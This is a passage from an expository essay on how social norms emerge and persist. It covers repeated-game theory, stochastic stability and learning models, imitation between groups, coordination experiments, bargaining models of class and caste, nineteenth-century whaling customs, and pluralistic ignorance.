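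In the village, the landlord and tenant get 9 and 1 under the customary norm, 6 each under the alternative, and 3 each with no norm. One simple way to measure dissatisfaction with an outcome is to add up how much more each person could have had under each of the others. Under the custom, the landlord has no complaint, but the tenant could have had 5 more with equal division and 2 more with no norm, for a total of 7. Under equal division, the total is 3, because the landlord could have had 3 more under the custom and the tenant has no complaint. With no norm, the total is 12. So equal division should seem most appropriate.

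That prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong, which is a virtue in a theory of norms. But the village may still keep the custom if the landlord is powerful. And when two rules give everyone the same payoffs, as driving on the left and driving on the right do, payoffs alone cannot explain which one becomes the norm.

Beliefs can matter even when people's interests are clear. In *Spontaneous norms among heterogeneous agents*, Zdybel models two buyers who can make a seller correct a fault only if both object. Neither knows which faults the other minds. Suppose each buyer loses 1 by objecting, whichever of them suffered the fault gains 6 from a correction, and each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. If a fault such as late delivery turns up in half of all periods, a buyer who expects his help to be returned will object on the other's behalf when he thinks the other is at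 least 11% likely to mind it too. If the fault turns up in only a tenth of periods, he needs to think the chance is at least 56%. Norms should therefore form more easily against frequent faults. With a rarer fault, two buyers who both mind it may do nothing because each underestimates how much the other cares, although one of them can sometimes start a norm by objecting first.

Large groups may be more predictable than small ones when people share a slight bias. Anthropologists find highly similar categories in large societies that developed independently, even though individuals differ widely in how they classify unfamiliar things. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola found that large separate populations in the laboratory also tended to arrive at similar categories.

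A calculation shows how group size could have this effect. Suppose 60% of people lean towards one way of classifying something and 40% towards another. The first way will have a majority in about 65% of groups of three and more than 90% of groups of 51. If groups adopt whatever most members favour at the start, small groups will often differ from one another, while large groups rarely will. When people have no shared bias, as with a list of names in random order, larger groups are no easier to predict.

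So we can often predict which acts a group will regulate, and sometimes how strictly, from who gets hurt and who can object. The exact rule is harder to predict, especially if several would work about equally well. If we knew only that the villagers drank from the stream, we could guess that they would restrict washing. To guess whether they would restrict where or when people washed, it would help to know where the first families built their houses and when they did their laundry.

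## Does competition between norms favour the efficient one?

A village's rule about washing may depend more on where its first families built than on how well it works. But people sometimes break rules, move away, or notice that the next village is doing better. Good norms might displace bad ones in this way, much as good products displace bad ones in a market. Whether they do depends on what could make a whole group switch from one norm to another.

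### How little stability proves

The folk theorem in game theory gives a reason to doubt that a norm does some good just because it has lasted for generations. The theorem applies when people play the same game repeatedly with no fixed last round. In any such game, there is a lowest payoff that the others can force on a player, however well he responds. Any feasible outcome that gives every player more than this minimum on average can be a Nash equilibrium, provided that the players care enough about the future.

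In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round, so the theorem covers every feasible outcome in which both players average more than 1. For example, both players could cooperate in every round, for 3 each, or only in odd-numbered rounds, for an average of 2. Suppose each round counts 0.9 as much as the one before, and both players will defect for ever if either breaks the pattern. If they cooperate only in odd-numbered rounds, a player who defects in one of those rounds gains 1 at once but loses 2 in every later odd-numbered round, which comes to about 8.5 after discounting. This wasteful pattern is therefore stable. It is also stable for one player to cooperate in every round and the other only in odd-numbered ones, for averages of 1.5 and 3.5.

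The threat to defect for ever is easy to believe here, because defecting is each player's best reply to a defector. In other games, punishing may hurt the punishers so much that nobody expects them to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that the result still holds for two players even if every punishment has to be worth carrying out when the time comes. Each player holds the other's payoff down for a limited number of rounds, and then both go back to the original pattern. With three or more players, their proof needs a further condition, which makes it possible to reward the punishers. Rewarding them is close to Coleman's answer to the second-order free-rider problem.

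In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. But Fudenberg and Maskin showed that if the game is long, a small chance that a player is irrational can bring back almost all the outcomes that are possible without a known last round. Which outcome results depends on the kind of irrationality.

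A norm's survival is therefore poor evidence that it is efficient. Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can sustain cooperation or "anything else" leads to the same conclusion. If competition does favour efficient norms, it must be because some stable outcomes are easier to leave than others.

### Learning and rare mistakes

Two models published by economists in 1993 show which of several stable outcomes people will end up in if they learn from experience and occasionally make mistakes. One is by H. Peyton Young, who reviews it and later work in *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015). In what Young calls adaptive play, each person sees only a sample of other people's recent choices and makes the best reply to it. Occasionally someone does something else, perhaps from inattention or curiosity.

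Only these mistakes can move a group away from a norm once it has reached one. They keep any norm from being permanent, but some norms take far more mistakes to dislodge than others. A norm is stochastically stable if the share of time the group spends following it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer. Usually only one norm is stochastically stable.

In the A/B game, A is the better choice only if more than three quarters of other people choose A. Suppose each person looks at a sample of 20 choices. If everyone has been choosing A, five mistaken Bs in the sample are enough to make B as good a choice as A, whereas it takes 15 mistaken As to make A as good as B if everyone has been choosing B.

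| | From A to B | From B to A |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistakes needed in a sample of 20** | 5 | 15 |
| **Chance of exactly that many, if people err one time in ten** | about 3% | about 1 in 110 billion |

One odd sample changes only one person's choice. But the mistaken Bs stay on record for a while, so other people may draw them too and reply with B, which puts more Bs on record until the whole group has switched. The group can switch back to A in the same way, but only after a much rarer accident. In the long run, the group spends nearly all its time at B-B, although everyone would be better off at A-A.

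Game theorists call B the risk-dominant option because it is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to pick either option. Against such a player, B earns 3 and A earns 2 on average. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, also found that the risk-dominant option wins in games of this kind, in a model where the option that is doing better gains followers and random "mutations" never stop.

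Efficiency still matters in these models. If two A players each received 7 instead of 4, A would average 3.5 against an even mix and would be risk-dominant as well as efficient. The break-even point is a payoff of 6, twice that of B. So this kind of competition removes norms that are much worse than the alternative but can preserve those that are only somewhat worse.

The result also depends on mistakes being equally common under both norms. People who are doing well may have less reason to experiment. If they erred one time in ten under B and only one time in 2,000 under A, the accident that ends B would be about 19 times as likely as the accident that ends A. Competition would then favour the efficient norm, but contentment seems unlikely to make mistakes two hundred times rarer.

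The long run may also be too long to matter. In a population of 100 where everyone chooses A, anyone may meet anyone, and each person errs one time in ten, the chance that 25 or more err in the same period is roughly 1 in 75,000. In a population of 1,000, the chance that 250 or more err is less than 1 in 10^40. A large, well-mixed population that started with the good norm would therefore keep it for longer than any society has existed, and one that started with the bad norm would keep it even longer.

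Attitudes to risk also matter, but the calculations so far assume that people go by average payoffs. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) drops this assumption for games in which one equilibrium pays more and the other is safer. It proves that there is a single threshold of risk-taking. In a large enough population, only the better-paying equilibrium is stochastically stable above the threshold, and only the safe one below it. In the A/B game, A wins only if people like risk enough to prefer a coin toss between 4 and 0 to a certain 3. Few people do, so the result from 1993 stands for most populations.

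### What helps the better norm

Small neighbourhoods can help B spread, although they might also seem to help A, since a few people could establish A among themselves without persuading everyone. On a long street where everyone has been choosing A and deals only with the people next door, two adjacent neighbours might switch to B by mistake. Each then has one neighbour who chooses A and one who chooses B, so B is their best reply and they stick to it. The people on either side of them are now in the same position, and they switch as well. Two mistakes are therefore enough to spread B along the whole street, however long it is. A small cluster of As on a street of Bs, by contrast, shrinks from both ends.

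The outcome changes if people copy whoever is doing best within two doors of them, instead of working out a best reply. Suppose three neighbours in a row choose A in a street of Bs. The middle A averages 4 per meeting, the two end As average 2, and every B gets 3. The nearest B on each side can see the middle A and copies him, so the cluster grows by one house at each end in every round. A small cluster of Bs in a street of As dies out, because each B can see an A who earns more.

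A person choosing a best reply sees that A would do badly among his present neighbours. An imitator looks instead at how A has done for people already surrounded by As. Copying them at first lowers his payoff from 3 to 2, and he comes out ahead only once the next household also adopts A.

Imitation can favour the efficient norm even without neighbourhoods if the population is small. Suppose 20 people who all choose B meet in random pairs, and afterwards everyone copies the highest earner. If two of them try A, they have a 1 in 19 chance of meeting each other, in which case they earn 4 and everyone else copies them. To get from A back to B, at least ten people would have to choose B by mistake at the same time, because with fewer mistakes two people choosing A are bound to meet, earn 4 and be copied. In a very large population, a few chance meetings barely change average earnings, and an imitator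 who compares those averages will keep choosing B until three quarters of people choose A.

People can also choose whom to deal with. A handful of people who want to play A can found their own village and earn 4 there, without waiting for three quarters of the population to agree. Others who hear of it have a reason to move. If newcomers brought up on B arrive slowly, they will find that they earn more there by playing A, and switch. But if people playing B ever make up more than a quarter of the village, B becomes the better choice for everyone, so the founders may need to limit how many newcomers they admit.

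Talking beforehand works particularly well in the A/B game. A player who intends to choose B gets 3 whatever the other player does, so she gains nothing by saying she will choose A. Her partner can therefore believe her if she says it. If a B-player earned slightly more against A than against B, she would have a reason to announce A whatever she meant to do, and her partner would have much less reason to believe her.

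Even a private signal could be enough. Suppose a few people in a population where everyone chooses B adopt a new greeting. They choose A with anyone who returns it, earning 4 each, and B with everyone else, earning 3. They never do worse than the rest and sometimes do better. Nobody gains by faking the greeting, because someone who gives it and then chooses B gets 3 instead of 4. In a prisoner's dilemma, cheats would learn the greeting and exploit those who trusted it.

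Most people in these models are too short-sighted to try to change the norm. Young thinks this assumption is reasonable for large populations, where one person can rarely affect what others do. In a village or a small profession, a respected person might set a public example and win more respect if the new norm turns out well. But the people best placed to do this also have the most to lose if they fail. Young suggests this is one reason duelling, which was entrenched in the upper classes, lasted so long.

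### Copying better-off groups

The examples of the street and the new village suggest that a population divided into groups may find better norms more easily than a single large one. Boyd and Richerson (2002) developed this idea in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*. They observed that norms that benefit groups are common. Existing models could explain why such norms last, but not why there are so many of them. Boyd and Richerson took a standard model of imitation, in which people tend to copy those who earn more, and let people also copy members of neighbouring groups.

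A simplified version uses the A/B game. Suppose a village of Bs lies next to a village of As. From time to time, each person compares his earnings with someone else's, and if the other person earned more, he may copy them. The larger the difference, the more likely he is to copy. Comparisons within the B village favour B, because the first few people who try A there do badly, but comparisons with the A village, where everyone earns 4, favour A.

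On these assumptions, the B village switches completely if more than 36% of its people's comparisons are with A villagers. If only 10% are, the village settles at about 4% of its people choosing A. If the A-A payoff were 5 each instead of 4, about 18% would be enough for a complete switch. So a good norm can spread from village to village, as each one that switches becomes an example to the next. This requires that people compare themselves with neighbouring villagers fairly often and that the norm makes a visible difference.

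The same process lets people combine norms from different places. A village can copy one neighbour's rule about clean water and another's rule about fences. Boyd and Richerson regard this recombination as a further result of their model.

Whether this is really selection between groups is open to dispute. Jason Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks why the norm spreads within each new group, and whether it must benefit individuals to do so. In the simplified village, those who choose A earn less than their neighbours who choose B until three quarters of the villagers have switched. Up to that point, villagers switch only because they are copying the better-off village. After it, those who choose A earn more than their neighbours, so self-interest leads the rest to switch and gives everyone a reason to stay with A. Unlike altruists in older theories of group selection, nobody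 has to make a lasting sacrifice for the group. This makes the mechanism more believable, but limits it to norms that people have reason to follow once most others do.

### Is selection between groups fast enough?

Groups can also compete by destroying or absorbing one another. If groups with better norms win more often, their norms will spread even if nobody copies them. But groups don't collapse often. Using ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995 that this process would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single beneficial trait. This process might help explain why large societies differ from small ones, but it can't explain faster changes like the hunting territories of the Montagnais, which appeared within roughly a century of the growth of the fur trade.

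Migration could also erase the differences between groups before selection had time to act on them. This is a serious problem for genetic group selection, because migrants keep their genes, but they can change their norms. If a tenth of the people in an A village are newcomers who still choose B, A earns 3.6 on average and B earns 3, so the newcomers have a reason to switch to A. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, defend cultural group selection partly by arguing that culture can keep groups different even when people move between them.

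Even when selection between groups is fast, it may not favour norms that are efficient for everyone. Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz (2002) simulated groups that passed on institutions culturally and individuals who inherited behaviour genetically. They found that conflict between groups could help behaviour that benefits the group evolve. But a norm of bravery in raids can benefit one village by ruining another, and if every village adopts it, they may all be worse off than if none had. Copying is less harmful because people can adopt the norms of neighbours who live well without anyone being conquered, though a village that got rich by raiding would also attract imitators.

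Imitation has its own weakness, because people may not copy what pays. ASU News' *New research* (2025) describes a study by Minhua Yan, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (who helped build the model of copying) of the Derung, subsistence farmers in southwestern China who farm some land jointly. The Derung divide the harvest equally among participating households, so a household that sends two workers gets the same share as one that sends one. In 2015, a new tunnel opened the area to trade and paid work, so a day in the fields meant giving up more income. Yan, who lived there for 20 months, wanted to see whether the tunnel would change the norm to equal shares per worker. She expected to find that people follow norms for some combination of material gain, a clear conscience and other people's approval.

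She used interviews, invented cases and an economic game to find out what people wanted and what they thought others wanted. The farmers preferred equal shares per worker, knew that others did too, and did not expect anyone to think badly of them for dividing the harvest that way. They kept dividing it by household because that was their tradition ("we do what we have always been doing," one participant said) and because most other villagers followed it.

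This counts against any theory in which more rewarding behaviour spreads by itself, though it may not refute such a theory. The researchers studied the Derung only a few years after the tunnel opened, and norms can change slowly. The two rules also favour different households, since a household with one worker gets half under the old rule and would get only a third under the new one.

### Coordination failure in the laboratory

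Experiments can show whether people find the efficient outcome when it is in plain view and everyone would gain from it. The best-known ones are by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They put students in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times his own effort. These are some of the possible earnings:

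| | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose 7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **Choose 4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **Choose 1** | – | – | $0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7, where they earn almost twice as much as at 1, but one person who chooses 1 wastes the effort of all the others. Suppose a student thinks each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. With one partner, he does better by choosing 7 if he thinks the partner is more than 50% likely to choose it. In a group of 15, he has to think each of the other 14 is more than 95% likely to choose 7.

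Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, gives the results of the main versions. Some of the students played all the large-group versions in the order shown and then played in pairs.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| **Large group** | 72% reached the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| **Large group, effort free** | 96% reached the highest effort by round 5 |
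| **Large group, original payoffs again** | 84% reached the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| **Pairs, same partner every round** | 90% reached the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| **Pairs, new partner every round** | No clear trend |

The students understood the game, since nearly all of them chose 7 when effort was free. But once effort cost them money again, they dropped to the lowest level faster than before. This suggests that a temporary subsidy may not establish a good norm permanently, at least where a single defector can spoil the outcome for everyone.

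Fixed pairs did well with the same payoffs. A student with a permanent partner can choose 7 for a round or two at a small loss and hope that the partner follows. If he gets a new partner each round, most of the benefit of influencing one partner goes to strangers.

These groups settled much faster than theories of rare mistakes would lead us to expect. The students started with widely different efforts, saw the lowest one and moved towards it, rather than starting at a norm and leaving it only after an accident. Even so, in both the long-run theory and the experiment, people give up an outcome that is good only if nearly everyone sticks to it.

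In other experiments, Crawford explains, van Huyck and his colleagues based earnings on the median effort in groups of nine, so a single low choice no longer reduced everyone's earnings. Nearly every group converged on its own first-round median. With the usual payoffs, a group that began with a median of 4 would settle at $1.00 each, although everyone could have had $1.30. One student who tried 7 in that group would have earned 55 cents that round without moving the median. These groups neither fell to the lowest effort nor moved towards the highest, and small differences at the start persisted.

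Experimenters have since found several ways to get large groups to the efficient outcome. One is to let players choose whom they play with. Those who put in high effort then exclude those who don't, and the excluded players raise their effort to get back in. The mechanism is the same as in the new village, except that members can keep others out. Another way is to start with a small group and add players slowly. In an experiment published in 2006, Roberto Weber started with pairs, which coordinate easily. Some groups kept effort high as they grew to twelve, but only when the newcomers had seen how the group had played before.

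Auctioning the right to take part also works in the median game. Nobody would knowingly pay more for a place than they expect to earn from the game, so when the price is high, everyone who buys a place can infer that the other buyers expect high effort. The auction doesn't change the game's payoffs, only what the players can believe about one another. Few social norms have an entrance fee, but demanding initiations and long apprenticeships might have a similar effect by admitting only people who expect the others to do their part.

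## Who benefits when a norm serves some people and not others?

The students in the effort experiments all wanted the same outcome, and their only problem was reaching it. But many norms set people's interests against each other. If custom gives land to sons and none to daughters, brothers gain what sisters lose, even when everyone follows the custom. Calling such a norm good for "the group" hides that conflict.

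### Targets and beneficiaries

Coleman called a norm conjoint if its targets are also its beneficiaries, and disjoint if they are different people. A rule against jumping the queue is conjoint, since each person gives up the chance to push in but is spared other people's pushing. A rule that servants must stand while their employers sit is disjoint. Some cases depend on the period considered. If young people must give up their seats to old people, almost everyone bears the burden for some years and benefits later, but a rule that wives must obey their husbands never evens out this way.

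The argument that norms are efficient is much weaker for disjoint norms. In the group of ten, one person's act made each of the other nine lose 1. Here is what an effective norm against the act does if the act is worth 3 or 12 to the person doing it, leaving aside what people lose by punishing.

| | All ten can do the act | Only one person can do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Act worth 3** | Each gains 6 | He loses 3, the others gain 1 each |
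| **Act worth 12** | Each loses 3 | He loses 12, the others gain 1 each |

When all ten people can do the act, they all want a norm against it if the act is worth 3 to the person doing it, and none of them wants one if it is worth 12. When only one person can do it, the other nine want the norm even if he loses more than they gain. So wide support for a norm is some evidence that it is useful if the norm is conjoint, but very little if it is disjoint.

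People who want a norm also differ in their power to get it. Opp notes Coleman's passing remark that sanctions work better when the norm's beneficiaries have resources, such as money for lawyers or newspaper advertisements. A norm that saves a few rich people some trouble may therefore appear sooner than one that would save many poor people from serious harm.

### Dividing ten

A simple game shows how unfair an efficient outcome can be. Two people have 10 to divide, and each claims 3, 5 or 7 without knowing the other's claim. If the claims add up to 10 or less, each person gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

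| | Other claims 7 | Other claims 5 | Other claims 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim 7** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| **Claim 5** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 3 |
| **Claim 3** | 3, 7 | 3, 5 | 3, 3 |

If both players claim 5, a player who raises his claim gets nothing and one who lowers it gets 3, so equal shares are a Nash equilibrium. A 7-3 split is also an equilibrium, because the player with 3 would get nothing by claiming more and the player with 7 would get less by claiming less. Both outcomes use up the whole 10, so both are Pareto-efficient. Pareto efficiency therefore doesn't distinguish equal shares from a split in which one person gets more than twice as much as the other.

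In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished norms that solve a shared problem, such as a norm of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, from norms of partiality, which protect an unequal arrangement for the person it favours. The division game shows why that person might need protection. Suppose a man and a woman divide 10 every year, and he always gets 7 and she gets 3. She could claim 5 and wait for him to back down. Two years without agreement would lose her 6 and him 14. If he then gave in, she would gain 2 a year and recover her loss in three years. A norm of partiality weakens this threat. If everyone thinks that a person of her rank should not claim 5, she may not try, and if she does, the neighbours may take his side.

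The political scientist Jack Knight went further in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1993), arguing that social institutions, including informal rules, are by-products of conflicts over who gets what, and that differences in power shape the result. Power can simply mean having something to fall back on. Suppose that without an agreement a landlord would have 4 and his tenant would have nothing, and that an agreement would add 6 to their combined total. If they split the 6 equally, the landlord ends up with 7 and the tenant with 3. Once enough landlords and tenants have made this bargain, others come to expect it, and a tenant who asks for 5 seems unreasonable.

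Someone who thinks norms are efficient can accept all this and reply that even unequal parties gain by avoiding waste. The landlord and the tenant each get 3 more by agreeing than by failing to agree. Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Role of Power Imbalance for the Emergence of Conflict* notes that settling such conflicts peacefully usually brings a large gain, which is why wasteful conflict puzzles researchers. Knight's theory would then explain the size of each share, and the parties' common interest would explain why they divide the whole 10.

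This reply works when the amount to be shared is fixed, but the rule often affects that amount. In the village with two possible harvest norms, a landlord with enough power to choose would keep the custom that produces the smaller harvest, because his share is larger under it. Powerful people have a reason to avoid waste only when they would get a good part of what they saved.

### How a meaningless label can produce classes

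Inequality can arise between people with equal power. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates people who play the division game with random partners. They learn as in Young's adaptive play, with occasional random claims, except that each person responds to what his own recent opponents claimed.

When everyone looks alike, the population usually ends up in one of two conditions. In one, everybody learns to claim 5. In the other, which Axtell and his co-authors call fractious, some people claim 7 and others claim 3, and people often switch between the two. Two people who both claim 7 get nothing, and two who both claim 3 leave 4 unclaimed. In one run, people averaged about a quarter of the total each, half of what they would have had under equal sharing. A 7-3 norm can't prevent these mismatched claims, because two strangers who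 look the same can't tell which of them is supposed to claim 7.

The researchers then gave each person a label, dark or light, that had nothing to do with ability. People now remembered dark and light opponents separately. With 50 people under each label, the outcome depended on the random starting conditions. In one run, nearly everyone was sharing equally after 150 rounds. In another, after 225 rounds, people shared equally within their own group, but when the two groups met, dark people claimed 7 and light people claimed 3.

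Chance can start this. Suppose a light person remembers 20 dark opponents, who all claimed either 5 or 7. If at least nine of them claimed 7, he does better by claiming 3 than by claiming 5. A dark person who remembers 20 light opponents, all claiming 3 or 5, does better by claiming 7 if at least 15 of them claimed 3. Each light person who switches to 3 makes it more rewarding for dark people to claim 7, and each dark person who switches to 7 gives light people more reason to claim 3.

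The label that lets people avoid waste also makes them unequal. In the fractious state, each person gets about 2.5. Under the discriminatory norm, a light person gets 3 from every dark partner, who gets 7. Both are better off than in the fractious state, though the dark partner gains about nine times as much. Compared with equal sharing, the norm takes 2 from the light person and gives it to the dark partner.

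Some unequal outcomes are also wasteful. In a third run, the dark people shared equally among themselves and took the larger share in dealings with the light people, who remained fractious among themselves.

Axtell and colleagues report that equal sharing, both within and between the groups, is stochastically stable if memories are long enough and the population is large relative to memory length. This means it prevails in the very long run if random claims are rare. But even with only ten people of each colour and memories of ten claims, changes from a class system to equality were too rare to study systematically, so the long-run result would be little help to people born into the lower class.

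### Power by association

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has developed these models further. LSE's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* describes her work with Justin Bruner on whether power, which helps a person in a single bargain, also affects what whole groups come to expect. LaCroix and O'Connor (2020), in *Power by Association*, found that it can, even when most members of the two groups are alike. Under a range of conditions, a group's powerful members win better terms for the whole group.

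Suppose, for example, that in the division game 45% of dark people get 4 if the claims total more than 10, and everyone else gets nothing. At first, 40% of light people claim 3 and the other 60% claim 5.

| Average payoff at the start | Claim 7 | Claim 5 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Powerful dark person** | 5.2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Ordinary dark person** | 2.8 | 5 | 3 |

The powerful dark people claim 7 and the other dark people claim 5. Light people see only the colour of the person they are dealing with. Since 45% of dark people claim 7, a light person averages 2.75 by claiming 5 and gets 3 for certain by claiming 3, so light people learn to claim 3. Once most light people do this, ordinary dark people also gain by claiming 7, although they have nothing to fall back on.

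If chance alone decided which group came out ahead, we would expect women to have the better terms in about half of all societies. They don't, and power would help explain why. According to a review of O'Connor's *The Origins of Unfairness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that which sex does which work is partly a matter of convention, but that in most societies the resulting roles give men and women unequal access to power, which allows the unfairness to last.

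Not every model leads to inequality. In a 2025 lecture, O'Connor mentioned conditions that make fairness certain to emerge, such as when people tend to meet others who behave as they do. People who claim 5 then mostly meet one another and do well, while people who claim 7 mostly meet one another and get nothing. Labels work against this if they lead people to make different claims to different groups. When Nautilus asked O'Connor in *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power* whether the models hold in the real world, she answered "maybe". The models show that inequality needs very little to start, but showing how any particular inequality began takes historical evidence.

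### Caste and the fear of exclusion

A light person who claims too much loses one deal, but in Akerlof's model of caste in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976), someone who breaks the rules risks losing all his deals, because other people will also shun anyone who keeps dealing with him.

Imagine a village of 21 traders, each of whom earns 1 a year from dealing with each of the other 20. Caste rules forbid them to hire certain workers, whose skills would raise those earnings to 1.25 per partner. None of the traders has anything against the workers, and all would rather earn 25 than 20. But suppose each expects the others to shun anyone who breaks the rule or trades with someone who has. If one of them hires a forbidden worker, his income falls from 20 to nothing, and a neighbour who keeps trading with him loses his other 19 partners. So everyone obeys and is ready to shun offenders,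 even though nobody values the rule. Since nobody breaks it, nobody finds out whether the others would carry out the threat.

Traders could escape by breaking the rule together and dealing with one another. If 17 of the 21 did so, each would have 16 partners and earn 20, the same as before, so 18 would be needed for them to earn more. The workers they hired would gain too, but workers from the favoured caste might lose their protected jobs, so ending the rule would not necessarily be a Pareto improvement.

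The model shows that fear of exclusion could be enough to maintain caste, but actual castes may also last for other reasons. Hoff and Pandey's *Caste in Stone* (2026) explains caste partly by people's sense of identity, and describes men who turn down jobs tied to other castes. Such a man may fear what his neighbours would do, or he may feel that the work is beneath him, in which case he would still refuse it after the threat of exclusion had gone.

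In *A theory of social custom*, Akerlof (1980) argued that a custom can persist even when it harms those who follow it, if breaking it would damage their reputations. His example was an employer who pays a customary "fair" wage when he could hire people for less. This custom benefits workers who have jobs but keeps other people out of work, some of whom would accept the lower wage.

### The whalers

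Outsiders can also lose from rules that work very well for everyone who follows them. Nineteenth-century whalers had a serious problem to solve, because a single whale could be worth $2,000 to $3,000 when the average American family earned $600 to $800 a year. One crew might harpoon a whale and lose it, and another might catch it. Ellickson found that the whalers' rules on who owned it varied from one fishery to another:

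- British whalers off Greenland mostly hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly docile. A whale belonged to a crew as long as it was attached to their boat or ship. If it broke free, anyone could take it.
- Sperm whales swim faster, fight harder and travel in schools. Crews sometimes tied the harpoon line to a float and went after the next whale. American whalers therefore tended to give a whale to the crew whose harpoon struck first, provided they kept up the chase.
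- Around the Galápagos Islands, a crew that had slowed a sperm whale with a float shared it equally with the crew that finally caught it.

These rules rewarded the crew that did the hardest part of the work, and they let others take whales that the first crew had lost. Ellickson points out that whalers never adopted the simpler rule that a whale belonged to whoever held the carcass. That rule would have encouraged crews to wait while others did the hunting, then attach a stronger line and pull the whale away.

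The whaling captains mostly came from a few small ports and visited one another's ships at sea, so a captain who cheated risked his reputation. Ellickson found only five reported American cases about who owned a whale caught at sea. *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* (2009) agrees that the customs were remarkably effective, and that lawsuits were rare and violence rarer. It disputes Ellickson's belief that whalers followed the customs everywhere and that courts simply adopted them.

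For the whalers, these norms were conjoint, since a captain might strike first on one day and arrive late on another. But rules that helped crews work together also helped them kill whales faster, and no norm limited the total catch. Yun (2025), in *Navigating the Commons*, estimates that the number of whales fell by 14% between 1820 and 1850, and that each 1% fall reduced a firm's catch by about 5%. Together, these estimates imply that depletion cut catches by 54% for the same ships and crews. The average American ship caught about 25 whales a year in the 1820s and 12 in the 1850s, even though whaling methods had improved.

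Revenue per ship nevertheless rose from about $13,000 to $17,000 a year, in 1880 dollars, because whale products became more expensive. People who bought lamp oil therefore bore part of the loss. They were neither targets nor beneficiaries of the ownership rules, so counting only the gains and losses of people who followed the rules would leave out theirs.

Ellickson suggests that New Englanders may even have profited from overhunting, since they had reason to take the whales before competitors from elsewhere did. Yun's figures make this less convincing. In the late 1840s, about 750 of the world's roughly 900 whaling ships were American, so American whalers were mostly depleting one another's future catch. Individual owners could still have gained by taking their profits early and leaving the later losses to others.

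Ellickson also argues that a quota would have required a scientific understanding of whale breeding and a way to monitor catches around the world, which informal norms could hardly provide. That is a good reason not to expect a quota, but a norm of sparing young whales would have needed much less knowledge. Still, a captain alone at sea could have broken that norm unseen, and the next ship might have caught any whale he spared.

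## How can a norm that most people privately oppose take hold?

The whalers' rules suited whalers at other people's expense, but some norms don't suit even most of the people who follow them. In Hans Christian Andersen's story "The Emperor's New Clothes", swindlers sell the emperor a robe that they say is invisible to anyone stupid or unfit for office. Nobody can see it, but everybody praises it. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) use the story to ask why anyone would enforce a norm that he secretly wishes would go away. It is easy to see why people would obey such a norm, since others may punish them if they don't, and why they would enforce a norm they approve of.

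Akerlof's model of caste showed that fear of being shunned can keep a norm in place, even if most people privately oppose it, once everyone expects others to enforce it. The model did not show how people who dislike the norm would come to expect others to enforce it.

### Mistaken beliefs about other people

A norm that most people privately oppose may take hold because nobody knows that hardly anyone would enforce it. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for situations where most people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it.

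The best-known example is drinking among American college students, which the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller studied in 1993. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports that, in that study, students in all four years of college rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student or their own friends. They also thought other students' attitudes were more uniform than they were.

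In a 1986 survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, students picked one of five statements about drinking as their own view and one as the general attitude on campus. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, that getting drunk occasionally was acceptable if it did not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of those two as the campus attitude.

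Students may express more discomfort with drinking to a researcher than to their friends, which could explain part of the gap. But Prentice and Miller also found that students who believed their views differed from those of other students felt more alienated from the university, so the gap seems to have been real to them. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while the women's did not.

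Social pressure can lead people to misrepresent in public what they privately want, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. This can cause pluralistic ignorance. If ten villagers all praise a custom that nine of them dislike, each of the nine hears only praise from the others and may conclude that he is alone in disliking it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argued that much of the apparent support for the communist regime in the Soviet Union was an illusion of this kind. People hid their opposition partly because they feared that their neighbours would denounce them, though many of those neighbours were pretending too.

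A norm should be fragile if it rests only on people misjudging what others think. In Andersen's story, a child laughs at the naked emperor, and the crowd stops pretending that he is dressed. If the crowd had turned on the child instead, anyone else who felt like laughing would have kept quiet.

### Enforcing a norm to look sincere

Centola and colleagues propose that pressure from others makes people enforce unpopular norms as well as obey them. True believers want more than outward obedience, because someone who obeys only to win approval will stop when nobody is watching. People who obey reluctantly therefore worry that others will see through them. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how easily others can read their thoughts, which would make the worry worse. Reluctant followers can make themselves look like true believers by criticising someone who breaks the norm.

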